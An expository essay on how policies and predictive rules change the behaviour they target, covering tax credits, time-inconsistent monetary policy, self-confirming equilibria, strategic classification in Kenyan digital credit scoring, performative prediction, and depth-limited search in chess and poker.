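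Suppose a machine costs 100, firms need a return of 14 per cent on their money, and equipment loses 15 per cent of its value each year. After a year, the firm needs 114 to cover its outlay and return, and the used machine is worth 85, so owning it for the year costs 29. A permanent credit of 10 per cent lowers the initial outlay to 90, but it also lowers the used machine's value to 76.5, because a buyer can get a new one for 90. The yearly cost is then 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1. If the credit is about to expire, the used machine will still be worth 85, and the yearly cost is only 102.6 − 85 = 17.6.

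Even when there is no investment tax credit, firms that expect one next year have a reason to delay investment, since whatever they buy now will soon lose value.

| What firms expect | Yearly cost without the credit | Yearly cost with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit at first, then a permanent one | 29 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Credits lasting one year, about five years apart | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
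| Credits lasting one year, every other year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

In Lucas's model, firms' investment changes in proportion to this cost. Switching on the credit therefore has about 4.5 times as large an effect in the second row as in the first, and about 7 times as large in the third. Lucas warned that these ratios assume firms buy everything they want within a year, and that a more realistic delay would probably reduce them.

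These calculations are possible only because the firms know how often the government offers the credit. Lucas thought nobody could reliably forecast the effects of a one-off measure that followed no known pattern, since the forecaster would have to guess how people would interpret it. He therefore recommended comparing rules that the government had announced and people understood.

### Why a sensible policymaker creates inflation

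According to the scientific background to Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004), the rapid acceptance of Lucas's critique left economists in need of a new framework that gave people's perceptions of policy an integral role. Kydland and Prescott supplied part of it by asking what happens when a policymaker understands the economy perfectly and makes the best choice each time. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, work through a simple version. Leaving out a weight on the first term, the policymaker's loss is

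z = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Lower values of z are better. The first term is the cost of inflation, and the second is the benefit of unexpected inflation. Unexpected inflation can raise employment, which is a benefit if taxes and unemployment pay have made the natural rate of unemployment too high. It also reduces the real value of the government's debt. In 1981 that debt was about $1 trillion, so each unexpected percentage point of inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

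Let b be 4. If the policymaker takes expectations as given, the loss changes with inflation at the rate π − 4, so the best choice is 4 per cent whatever people expect. The table gives the loss in each case:

| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker chooses 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Policymaker chooses 4% | −8 | 8 |

If people expect no inflation, choosing 4 per cent would give the policymaker a loss of −8. But people can work out what the policymaker will do, so they expect 4 per cent. The inflation then surprises no one and doesn't raise employment, and the loss is +8. Choosing zero while people still expect 4 per cent would raise the loss to 16. If the policymaker could commit to zero in advance, and people believed it, the loss would be 0.

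The formula from the opening section shows where the difference comes from. Counting the effect of the choice on expectations,

dz/dπ = (π − 4) + 4 · (dπᵉ/dπ)

A policymaker who sets inflation year by year chooses after people have formed their expectations, so dπᵉ/dπ is 0 and the best choice is 4 per cent. If the policymaker commits to a rule that people believe, expected inflation changes by exactly as much as actual inflation, so dπᵉ/dπ is 1 and the best rule is zero inflation. Commitment thus changes the policymaker from follower to leader. Without it, the policymaker is right to treat expectations as fixed at the moment of choice, but harm results because people know that it will always do so.

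A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan in advance but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Zero inflation is time-inconsistent here. The problem doesn't require a greedy or foolish government. As Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Kydland and Prescott showed that it can arise even in a society of identical households.

Inflation of 4 per cent requires the public to look ahead, so a more perceptive public can leave everyone worse off. If people simply expected last year's inflation to continue, a policymaker who counted next year's losses at 90 per cent of this year's would choose inflation of only 0.4 per cent, because higher inflation now would raise expectations later. When people instead predict the policymaker's choice, inflation is 4 per cent, because a moderate choice this year does nothing to lower next year's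 expectations.

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, another paper by Barro and Gordon, uses this reasoning to explain why reasonable policymakers might allow high and variable growth in the money supply. Alan Blinder, who was vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, objected that he and his colleagues had not been trying to push unemployment below the natural rate. If central bankers don't want surprise inflation, b and the inflation the model predicts are both close to zero. The model may therefore fit only some periods.

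### Flood plains and promises

Kydland and Prescott also give the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost of a dam. Even if the government announces that it will never build a dam, people who know how it makes decisions will build houses anyway, because they expect it to change its mind once the houses are up. The government then builds the dam. Each decision is right when the government makes it, but the result is worse than if the government had been unable to build one.

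Patents raise the same difficulty. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public would benefit if every company could make it. But if a government cancelled patents whenever this was true, people would invent less.

As these examples show, people respond to what they expect a policymaker to do, and a policymaker who is free to build the dam can't convince them that it won't. This answers an old argument for leaving policymakers free to decide. As Stanley Fischer noted in 1988, discretion had seemed better than any rule until 1977, because a policymaker with discretion could always adopt whatever the rule prescribed.

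A rule can prescribe different actions in different situations. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes non-activist rules, such as never giving flood relief, from activist rules, which specify in advance how the response will vary with circumstances. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules, so that people could tell when a government broke them. They suggested that Congress might pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. Such a delay makes it harder to deal with unforeseen emergencies, and they would have allowed exceptions for those.

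Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In one version by Barro and Gordon, people trust the policymaker's announced rate until inflation surprises them, then expect 4 per cent for a year before trusting it again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains 8 this year and costs 8 next year. Since the policymaker cares less about next year, cheating pays, and people would not believe the promise. They would believe a promise of slightly higher inflation, because it leaves less to gain by cheating. If the policymaker values next year's losses at a fraction q of this year's, the lowest rate people can believe is

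4(1 − q) / (1 + q)

That is about 0.2 per cent when q is 0.9 and 1.3 per cent when q is 0.5. The result depends on how long people withhold their trust after a surprise, and Barro and Gordon acknowledge that other lengths are possible.

### Mistakes that the data never correct

A government that is wrong about how people respond might hope to learn from experience. In the earlier example, where the natural rate is 6 per cent, suppose the government wants to minimize u² + π² and thinks its fitted line will stay put. With the line u = 7 − ½π, inflation of 2.8 per cent seems best. Once people expect 2.8 per cent, the line becomes u = 7.4 − ½π, and the government raises inflation to 2.96 per cent. After a few more rounds, inflation settles at 3 per cent, with the line at u = 7.5 − ½π.

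From then on nothing contradicts the government's belief. Unemployment averages 6 per cent, as the line predicts, and when inflation is accidentally a little higher or lower, unemployment moves along the line. The government never tries zero inflation because it thinks unemployment would then stay at 7.5 per cent permanently. In fact unemployment would return to 6 per cent once people expected zero inflation, and the government's loss would fall from 45 to 36.

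This situation is a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines the term to mean that each player chooses a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium also requires each strategy to be a best response to what the others would really do.

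Thomas Sargent applied the idea to the United States in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999). In his account, a government that keeps re-estimating a Phillips curve is drawn towards high inflation, much as in this example. Occasionally a run of chance events makes the curve look vertical, as if inflation had no effect on unemployment. The government then cuts inflation, and the new data support its decision for a while. This may explain the fall in American inflation in the 1980s, but the Federal Reserve may simply have accepted Friedman and Phelps's theory.

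It is impossible to tell from the inflation rate alone which problem a government has. In the example, a government that knew the truth but could not commit to low inflation would also end up at 3 per cent. It would need a way to convince people that inflation will be lower, whereas the mistaken government would need better evidence.

A short experiment might not provide that evidence. If the government cut inflation to zero while people still expected 3 per cent, unemployment would rise to exactly 7.5 per cent and seem to confirm the line. The government would learn that the rise in unemployment was temporary only if it kept inflation at zero until expectations fell. American inflation fell from 13.5 per cent in 1980 to 3.2 per cent in 1983, and monthly unemployment reached 10.8 per cent during that period. By 1988 unemployment had fallen to 5.5 per cent, with inflation at about 4 per cent.

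Timothy Cogley and Sargent later asked why the Federal Reserve had waited so long to cut inflation, given that by the early 1970s the data already favoured the view that there was no lasting trade-off. In *The Conquest of US Inflation* (2005), they suggest the reason was caution. Even a policymaker who thought the older models were probably wrong might hesitate to cut inflation if those models predicted that doing so would be disastrous.

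Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, separate mistakes that lead a planner to try a bad policy from mistakes that stop it trying a good one. In their example of the first kind, a ruler takes one of a peasant's four units of corn in peacetime and all four in wartime. War comes half the time, so planting leaves the peasant 1.5 units on average, which is better than the payoff of 1 from eating the seed. An adviser notices that high taxes bring in four units and low taxes only one, and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then stops planting, and revenue falls to zero, which exposes the mistake.

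Their example of the second is two countries competing for a foreign investor with two units to invest. Each unit is worth 3 to the country and the investor combined if the country grants the investor a monopoly, and 4 if it doesn't. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts both units in the other. In the record, the combined total is therefore 0 for a country that refuses and averages a little over 3 for one that grants a monopoly. Going by this record, an international agency that sets policy for both countries will keep the monopolies. But if both countries refused, the investor would still invest one unit in each, for a total of 4 per country. The record correctly shows what happens when one country refuses alone, but it includes no case in which both refused.

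An agency that knew the investor's payoffs could work this out without an experiment. Otherwise it has to try the policy, and an impatient agency may never try it. Fudenberg and Levine find that the second kind of mistake can last indefinitely when planners are impatient. When planners are patient, the first kind can do more harm.

Re-estimation can lead to worse results than a mediocre policy. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that used an investment tax credit to steady the economy, re-estimated how firms invested, and adjusted the credit again. In one case, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but performance declined after the third and ended up worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the process never settled, and the fluctuations grew with each round. These few cases used chosen numbers, so they show that such a failure is possible but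 don't show that it is common.

### Whether the instability is large

Lucas's deduction shows that θ will change, but not by how much. If it changes only slightly, the old estimates may still be good enough. American monetary policy seems to have changed a good deal since the 1960s, yet many statistical tests failed to find any change in simple models fitted to past data.

Glenn Rudebusch tried to explain this in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005). He took models in which people look ahead, changed the central bank's rule by about as much as it had changed historically, and examined how much the simple fitted equations would shift. They shifted too little for the usual tests to detect. For policy changes of that size, a forecaster who ignored people's response might make only small errors.

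Jesper Lindé found more reason for concern in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001). He simulated an economy in which the critique mattered by design, and a standard test often failed to detect it in samples as short as those economists have. The two studies agree that passing such a test proves little. They probably disagree about the size of the effect largely because they used different models of how people respond.

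Models that include people's expectations can be unstable too. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 1999 that some forward-looking models had been less stable across policy changes than older backward-looking ones. A model that represents expectations badly may be a worse guide than one that leaves them out.

Lucas and Sargent's remedy was to estimate people's preferences and work out how they would behave under each rule. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that this strategy is vulnerable to Lucas's own critique. If governments change their rules from time to time, rational people will expect them to, and will not treat each new rule as permanent. A forecaster who assumes that people treat each new rule as permanent is again misdescribing what they expect.

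The inflation of 2022 shows how hard it is to settle the matter from events. In June of that year, with American inflation at 9.1 per cent, the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers said that containing it would take five years of unemployment above 5 per cent, or one year at 10 per cent. A year later inflation had fallen to 3.0 per cent and unemployment was still 3.6 per cent. People may have still expected roughly the 2 per cent inflation that the Federal Reserve had promised, which would have allowed inflation to fall without the unemployment needed in the 1980s. But supply chains were recovering and energy prices were falling at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the promise contributed.

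### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

Economists can sometimes predict the effects of a new policy rule without a detailed model of how people make decisions. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) starts from policy shocks, which are occasions when a central bank departed from its usual rule. An older method, by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, imitates a new rule by adding a surprise in every period. Lucas's objection applies to this method because people in the calculation keep expecting the old rule.

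McKay and Wolf instead combine several shocks at the start, including announcements about later interest rates. Suppose the new rule would have raised interest rates by one point this year and half a point next year. One past surprise raised rates by a point for a single year and lowered inflation by 0.2 points. Another time, the bank announced that rates would be a point higher the following year, and inflation immediately fell by 0.3 points. The first shock plus half the second reproduces the whole path of rates that people would expect under the new rule, and lowers this year's inflation by 0.35 points. In practice, the rates that a rule requires also depend on inflation, so they look for a combination of shocks that produces rates and inflation consistent with the rule.

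The method works under two conditions. First, effects must be proportional, so that a policy change twice as large has twice the effect and a cut has the opposite effect of a rise. Second, people must care only about the path of interest rates they expect, not whether it comes from a new rule or a departure from the old one. McKay and Wolf show that many standard models of the business cycle satisfy the second condition. That condition fails if people treat the central bank's decisions as clues to something the bank knows and they don't, because a new rule would change what each decision reveals.

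Reproducing every possible path of interest rates would require many different shocks, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf used two well-known series of shocks, one in which rates changed briefly and one in which they changed gradually. They asked how a fall in investment would have affected the economy under several alternative rules. The two series were enough to imitate most of these rules quite accurately, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but not one that holds interest rates constant.

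Because the method assumes proportional effects, it suits comparisons between policies for smoothing ordinary economic fluctuations. McKay and Wolf say it is less suitable for a change in the inflation target, which would alter the inflation rate people expect in normal times. The governments that tried to lower unemployment through permanently higher inflation were making that kind of change.

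## Credit scoring when applicants adapt to the rule

Lenders face the problem Lucas described. Their records show which habits went with repayment when nobody had a reason to change them, but once a lender rewards a habit, more people will take it up. In Kenya, where 27 per cent of adults had a digital loan outstanding in 2018, lending apps compute credit scores from data on how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months. Once he had worked out what the program rewarded, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

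Lenders usually keep their rules secret and refit them when they stop working. Björkegren and colleagues instead estimated how people would respond to any rule the lender might adopt, and chose the rule that would work best after those responses.

### What an applicant will change

Suppose a rule adds β to an applicant's credit limit for each unit of some behaviour. Changing the behaviour by d units costs the applicant ½cd², so small changes are cheap and large ones get steadily harder. The applicant gains βd − ½cd², which peaks where β − cd = 0, or

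d = β / c

The change is therefore the weight divided by the cost.

Take a lender for whom the right credit limit, in dollars, is

200 + 40x₁ + 28x₂

Here x₁ is how often the applicant sends money by phone and x₂ is how many days they spend at a regular workplace. Both are measured in standard deviations above the average, and they are unrelated. Transfers predict more, but they are easier to fake because two friends can send the same money back and forth. The value of c is 25 for transfers and 125 for workplace days, with costs in the same units as credit. Half the applicants adjust their behaviour and the rest never do.

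If the lender publishes the weights 40 and 28, adjusters raise x₁ by 1.6 and x₂ by 0.22, which adds about $70 to their limits. The table gives the typical error (the root of the average squared error) once they have adjusted:

| Rule | Typical error |
|---|---|
| $200 for everyone | $48.8 |
| Weights 40 and 28 | $49.7 |
| Weights 40 and 28, all limits lowered by $35.1 | $35.1 |
| Weights 25 and 25, all limits lowered by $15 | $21.4 |

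A fixed-behaviour forecast puts the error of the second rule at zero, yet it does slightly worse than ignoring the applicants' behaviour altogether. Lowering every limit by $35.1 corrects the average, but people who didn't adjust then get $35.1 too little and adjusters get $35.1 too much. To narrow that gap, the lender has to reduce the weights. If G = β₁²/c₁ + β₂²/c₂ is the amount an adjuster gains, and the lender corrects the average, the mean squared error is

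(40 − β₁)² + (28 − β₂)² + G²/4

The first two terms are the cost of making too little use of the information, and the third is the cost of faking. The minimum is where

β₁ = 40 / (1 + G/2c₁)  and  β₂ = 28 / (1 + G/2c₂)

which gives 25 for both weights, with G = 30. The lender cuts the weight on transfers by 15 and the weight on workplace days by only 3.

This result depends on people differing in how easily they can fake. If everyone could fake equally well, all limits would rise by the same amount, and the lender could subtract that amount and keep the original weights, though applicants would still waste their effort. If the people who find faking easiest are also the best borrowers, faking helps the lender identify them, as a degree can help employers identify productive workers in Spence's job-market game, and a larger weight may be better.

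### The experiment in Nairobi

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Bjorkegren and Blumenstock, 2019) reports a trial that was registered before it began. The researchers installed an app on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi to record more than 1,000 measures of phone use. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to a rule's predictions about them, such as whether they had a high income.

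In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed how they behaved without incentives. In others the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers varied the behaviour and the payment at random, which let them estimate c for each behaviour. Their estimates, in cents per action squared, were 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. By the formula above, paying one cent per action should produce about 29 more texts a week but only two more calls.

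In the last phase participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, say, that they were high earners. Half of the comparison was a standard rule, fitted with a method called LASSO that drops weak predictors, and the other half was a "strategy-robust" rule that allowed for people's responses. These were the two rules for income:

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it | Standard weight (cents) | Strategy-robust weight (cents) |
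|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The researchers also randomly chose which participants would see the weights, along with a calculator for trying out different behaviour. Among participants who saw only the goal, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. Among those who could see the weights, 75 per cent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction.

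The next table gives the typical error in the payments, pooled over all the characteristics the rules tried to guess:

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to adapt | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Model's prediction for the disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |

With disclosure, the strategy-robust rule's error was 11 per cent smaller, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap ($3.68 against $3.48) could easily be due to chance. The small advantage under secrecy is also uncertain.

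Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent. Disclosing the strategy-robust rule instead gave an error only 9.3 per cent higher than that of the secret standard rule. Secrecy still gave the most accurate payments, but the test favoured it. Nobody faced a secret rule for a characteristic after seeing the disclosed one, whereas a lender's customers can share what they learn for months.

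The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they chose which characteristics to test partly because the two rules differed enough, and that this tends to favour cases where faking matters. Phone use also explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence scores. And the model was better at ranking rules than at predicting the size of their errors. For the standard rule, it predicted an error of $7.78, but the error in the experiment was $4.64.

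### Yes-or-no decisions

Many lenders either accept or refuse an applicant. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models such decisions as a Stackelberg game. The leader, called the "Jury", publishes a rule for sorting people. The "Contestant" sees the rule and may spend resources to change their features before the Jury applies it. In this problem, known as strategic classification, the Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

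Suppose applicants who start with a score of at least 60 will repay, approval is worth 10 to an applicant, and raising the score by one point costs the applicant 1. If the bank sets the pass mark at 60, everyone who starts at 50 or above will reach it. Raising the mark to 70 means that exactly those who start at 60 or above will pass.

The best rule is easy to find with one score, but it can be extremely hard to compute with many features. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But they found efficient methods for "separable" costs, where the cost of changing features splits into a part that depends on the starting features and a part that depends on the final ones. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a more modest goal, finding a rule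 that no small adjustment would improve, is also impossible in polynomial time unless P and PLS, two classes of problem that computer scientists generally believe to be different, are the same.

### Where retraining stops

A lender could skip the model and refit its rule whenever borrowers adapt. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the usual framework for studying this. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using rule θ, and ℓ is the loss from a prediction, the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the rule itself produces:

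PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal rule minimizes PR, whereas a performatively stable rule only has to be the best rule for the data it produces. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) puts it informally, those data can't show that another rule would be better. Stability resembles the self-confirming equilibrium in which a government kept inflation at 3 per cent because its own data seemed to justify doing so.

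In the example with transfers and workplace days, refitting the rule each time people adapt moves the weight on transfers from 40 to 23, then to 32, 27 and 30, until it settles at about 29. The typical error is then $22.4, compared with $21.4 for the best rule. Refitting does not reach the best rule because each round holds the amount of faking fixed at its current level, although a lower weight would reduce it.

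The gap can be much larger. Suppose a lender predicts that a share θ of a group will default, and charges more interest when θ is higher. The interest makes default more likely, so the actual share is

0.05 + 0.8θ

A lender that starts with a prediction of 5 per cent sees 9 per cent default, updates its prediction, sees 12.2 per cent, and carries on until it reaches 25 per cent. A quarter of the group then defaults, just as predicted. The mean squared error of the prediction works out as

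0.05 + 0.7θ − 0.6θ²

which is 0.1875 at the stable prediction of 25 per cent. If the lender predicted no defaults and charged accordingly, only 5 per cent would default and the error would be 0.05. Nothing in the data collected at 25 per cent reveals this.

The same formula shows why accuracy can be a bad goal. If the lender predicts that everyone will default, the interest it charges will drive 85 per cent of the group into default. The error is then 0.15, which is also lower than the error of the stable prediction. A lender that started at 60 per cent and improved its accuracy in small steps would end up predicting that everyone will default. Perdomo and colleagues prove that performative risk can be hump-shaped in this way even when the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough for retraining to converge.

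They also show that a stable rule comes close to the best one when the data respond only slightly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that in other cases it can be far from the best, and give conditions under which a planner can minimize the performative risk directly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) links stability to no-regret learning, a family of methods whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. This helps explain which procedures reach a stable rule, but not how a lender already stuck at one with 25 per cent default could do better.

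Retraining may also never settle on a stable rule. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, with numbers chosen to make faking very harmful, the retrained rule kept alternating between heavy and light weight on the behaviour that was easiest to fake. Its mean squared error was above 1,000 even in the better rounds, against about 7 for the strategy-robust rule. In a simulation using the costs measured in Kenya, the retrained rule nearly matched the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The retrained rule for predicting intelligence ended up less accurate than the original rule.

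A lender that finds the best rule still has to stick to it. With both weights at 25, fresh data would suggest that raising them to 31 and 26 cuts the error from $21.4 to $20.3, but the error would rise to $24.1 once applicants responded. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, point out that a competitive lending market settles on the decisions that look best after lenders see the data, so a single lender may be unable to keep using the better rule. They suggest that government policy or even collusion might make lending decisions more accurate.

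### When adapting makes a better borrower

So far the models have treated every change as fakery, but an applicant who takes a steady job to get a larger loan really is more likely to repay. Let h be the amount by which one unit of changed behaviour raises the right credit limit. An adjuster changes by β/c, gains β · β/c and deserves h · β/c, so the error is

(β − h) · β/c

If h is zero, all of the gain is undeserved. If a new day at work is as good a sign as an old one, h is 28, and the original weight of 28 causes no error. Reducing the weight to 25 would then only discourage people from finding work.

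A lender can't tell from past correlations whether changing a feature would make an applicant more likely to repay or only raise their score, because the correlations are the same either way. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing a rule to encourage improvement therefore requires knowing what causes the outcome. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (2025) examines how to encourage useful effort fairly and how much doing so reduces accuracy.

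The Kenyan experiment doesn't show how often people improve in response to a scoring rule, because its rules were designed to predict characteristics that participants already had, such as high income, and making more calls didn't raise anyone's income. Real borrowers may improve. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, people listed getting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in their mobile-money accounts. Some of them may have moved money around only to look like savers, but savings can also help repay a loan.

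### Who pays for the defence

Raising the pass mark from 60 to 70 made all the bank's decisions correct, but people who deserved a loan with a score of 60 now have to spend 10 to get it. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli and colleagues proved that, in their model, any gain the institution makes by guarding against applicants who adapt increases the burden on qualified people.

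The burden is worse for people who find it harder to adapt. Suppose each point is twice as hard to gain for a second group, so its members can gain at most 5 points instead of 10. A pass mark of 70 then excludes those who started between 60 and 65, although they would have repaid. A mark of 65 is right for them but lets in members of the first group who started as low as 55. At 67 the bank makes both mistakes. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan found this pattern in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019). They also found cases in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group left both groups worse off and benefited only the institution.

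In Nairobi, people who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 per cent easier to change their behaviour. When the researchers allowed for differences that no recorded trait explained, a person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th.

Checking applicants' claims might spread the burden more fairly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes using the risk of an audit to deter faking. A penalty for proven faking raises c for people who fake and does little harm to honest applicants, provided that the auditor seldom accuses them by mistake. The penalty would not deter behaviour that is real but done only for show, such as sending a friend 50 text messages.

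### How well a lender must know the costs

Estimating the costs in Kenya took months of randomized payments. To test whether a survey could replace the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, 13 of them experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to various incentives. The respondents showed little sense of which behaviours were easier to change. Across seven behaviours in the two main rules, the costs implied by the survey varied by less than a factor of two, while those from the experiment varied by a factor of about 100.

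Even these guesses helped with income, though not with intelligence. According to the model fitted to the experiment, a disclosed income rule based on the survey would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs.

After the experiment, the researchers found that their cost estimates weren't the best fit to the data, and that most of the rules had relied on a wrong formula for how much people differ. By their final model, the typical rule still achieved 90 per cent of the improvement they could have expected. They conclude that precise cost estimates may not be essential, as long as the rule avoids the behaviours that are easiest to exploit.

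That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a model that includes a number the researchers chose partly by judgement. The number sets how much people's ability to fake varies in ways the researchers could not observe. Early on they picked a value large enough to make the two rules noticeably different, and later checks against participants' behaviour gave them little reason to change it. With the number set to zero, the model predicted how disclosed rules would perform no better than assuming that nobody would adapt.

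Costs can also change after a lender has measured them. If phone companies make calls cheaper, borrowers can inflate their phone activity for less money, and the lender needs new weights even though borrowers are no more or less likely to repay.

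## Game-playing programs that misjudge the opponent's reply

Unlike a lender, who has to find out what applicants want and how hard it is for them to change, the designer of a chess program knows from the start that the opponent wants to win and which replies the rules allow. But there are far too many replies for the program to follow each one to the end of the game, so it stops early and estimates how the game would turn out from there. This works well in chess but can fail badly in poker, where it amounts to treating part of the opponent's behaviour as fixed.

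### Looking ahead in chess

Suppose a chess program playing White can use its queen to take a pawn that another pawn defends. If the program searches only its own move, it counts a gain of one pawn. It has to search Black's replies as well to find that Black can then take the queen, which is worth about nine pawns, leaving White about eight pawns down.

Minimax search makes this check for every sequence of moves up to some depth. If s is a position and s′ is any position one move later, the value of s to the program is

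V(s) = the largest V(s′), when it is the program's turn

V(s) = the smallest V(s′), when it is the opponent's turn

Minimax is backward induction for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and its forecast is response-inclusive.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means checking about 1.5 million sequences, and looking ten ahead means checking nearly 3 quadrillion. In practice, programs use depth-limited search, which stops at some depth and puts a value on each position reached, perhaps by counting the pieces or using a neural network. A search that stopped just after the queen took the pawn, and then counted pieces, would recommend the capture.

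The ideal value of a position is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) explains that a program that knows these values can work out an equilibrium strategy in any game where the players see everything. In chess, for example, the best way to continue depends only on the position, which both players can see.

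### A game where every plan looks equally good

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so they draw conclusions from each other's bets. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) gives the example of a player who bets with every good hand and calls with every bad one. An opponent would soon learn to tell the good hands from the bad by the bets. The right way to play a bad hand therefore depends on how the player would have played a good one, so a program can't evaluate the two separately.

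Brown and colleagues show the problem with a game they call Rock-Paper-Scissors+, in which any win or loss involving Scissors counts double. The table gives the first player's points:

| | Opponent plays Rock | Opponent plays Paper | Opponent plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose Rock 40 per cent of the time, Paper 40 per cent and Scissors 20 per cent. Against an opponent who plays this way, Rock loses one point 40 per cent of the time and wins two points 20 per cent of the time, so it averages 0 points. Paper and Scissors also average 0.

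Suppose a program playing Rock-Paper-Scissors moves first but keeps its move hidden. If it looks one move ahead and uses the equilibrium values for what follows, it assigns each of its three moves a value of 0. It therefore rates every strategy as equally good, including always playing Rock, even though an opponent who noticed that pattern could win every round by playing Paper.

Those values are correct only while the opponent keeps playing 40/40/20, so a program that relies on them makes a fixed-behaviour forecast of everything beyond its depth limit. In chess, the value of a position already includes the best reply to the move that led there, but in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the opponent's best reply depends on how often the program plays each move, which the program has yet to decide.

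### Giving the opponent a choice

Brown and colleagues address this by letting the opponent make one more decision at the depth limit. Each position there has several values instead of one, and each value corresponds to a strategy the opponent might follow for the rest of the game. The program then looks for the plan that does best when the opponent picks the strategy that is best for the opponent.

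The opponent must use the same strategy in all positions it can't tell apart. If it could choose after seeing the program's move, it would always answer Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock. The program would then always play Rock, because Rock would lose only one point and the other moves would lose two.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors+ the game ends with the opponent's move, so the continuation strategies can simply be Rock, Paper and Scissors. If the program plays the three moves with probabilities r, p and s, its average result is

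p − 2s if the opponent picks Rock

2s − r if the opponent picks Paper

2r − 2p if the opponent picks Scissors

The program maximizes the smallest of these. It can't make all three positive, because 40 per cent of the first, 40 per cent of the second and 20 per cent of the third always add up to 0. The best it can do is make all three 0, which requires p = 2s and r = 2s. Since the probabilities add up to 1, p and r are 0.4 and s is 0.2, which is the 40/40/20 equilibrium.

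Poker has far too many continuation strategies to include them all. The researchers first compute a "blueprint", a rough equilibrium for a simplified version of the whole game, and then produce a few alternatives to it. One method distorts the blueprint, for example by making the opponent ten times as likely to fold. The other starts with the blueprint as the only continuation strategy, solves the depth-limited game, finds the opponent's best response to the solution, adds that response to the set and repeats.

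In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the second method might start with only 40/40/20 in the set. If the program then settles on always playing Rock, the method adds Paper. The program may switch to always playing Scissors, so the method adds Rock. It may then switch to always playing Paper, so the method adds Scissors. All plans except 40/40/20 look worse only after this last addition. Until then, the program could still choose a plan that an adapting opponent would beat every time, so leaving out one important strategy can make the method fail.

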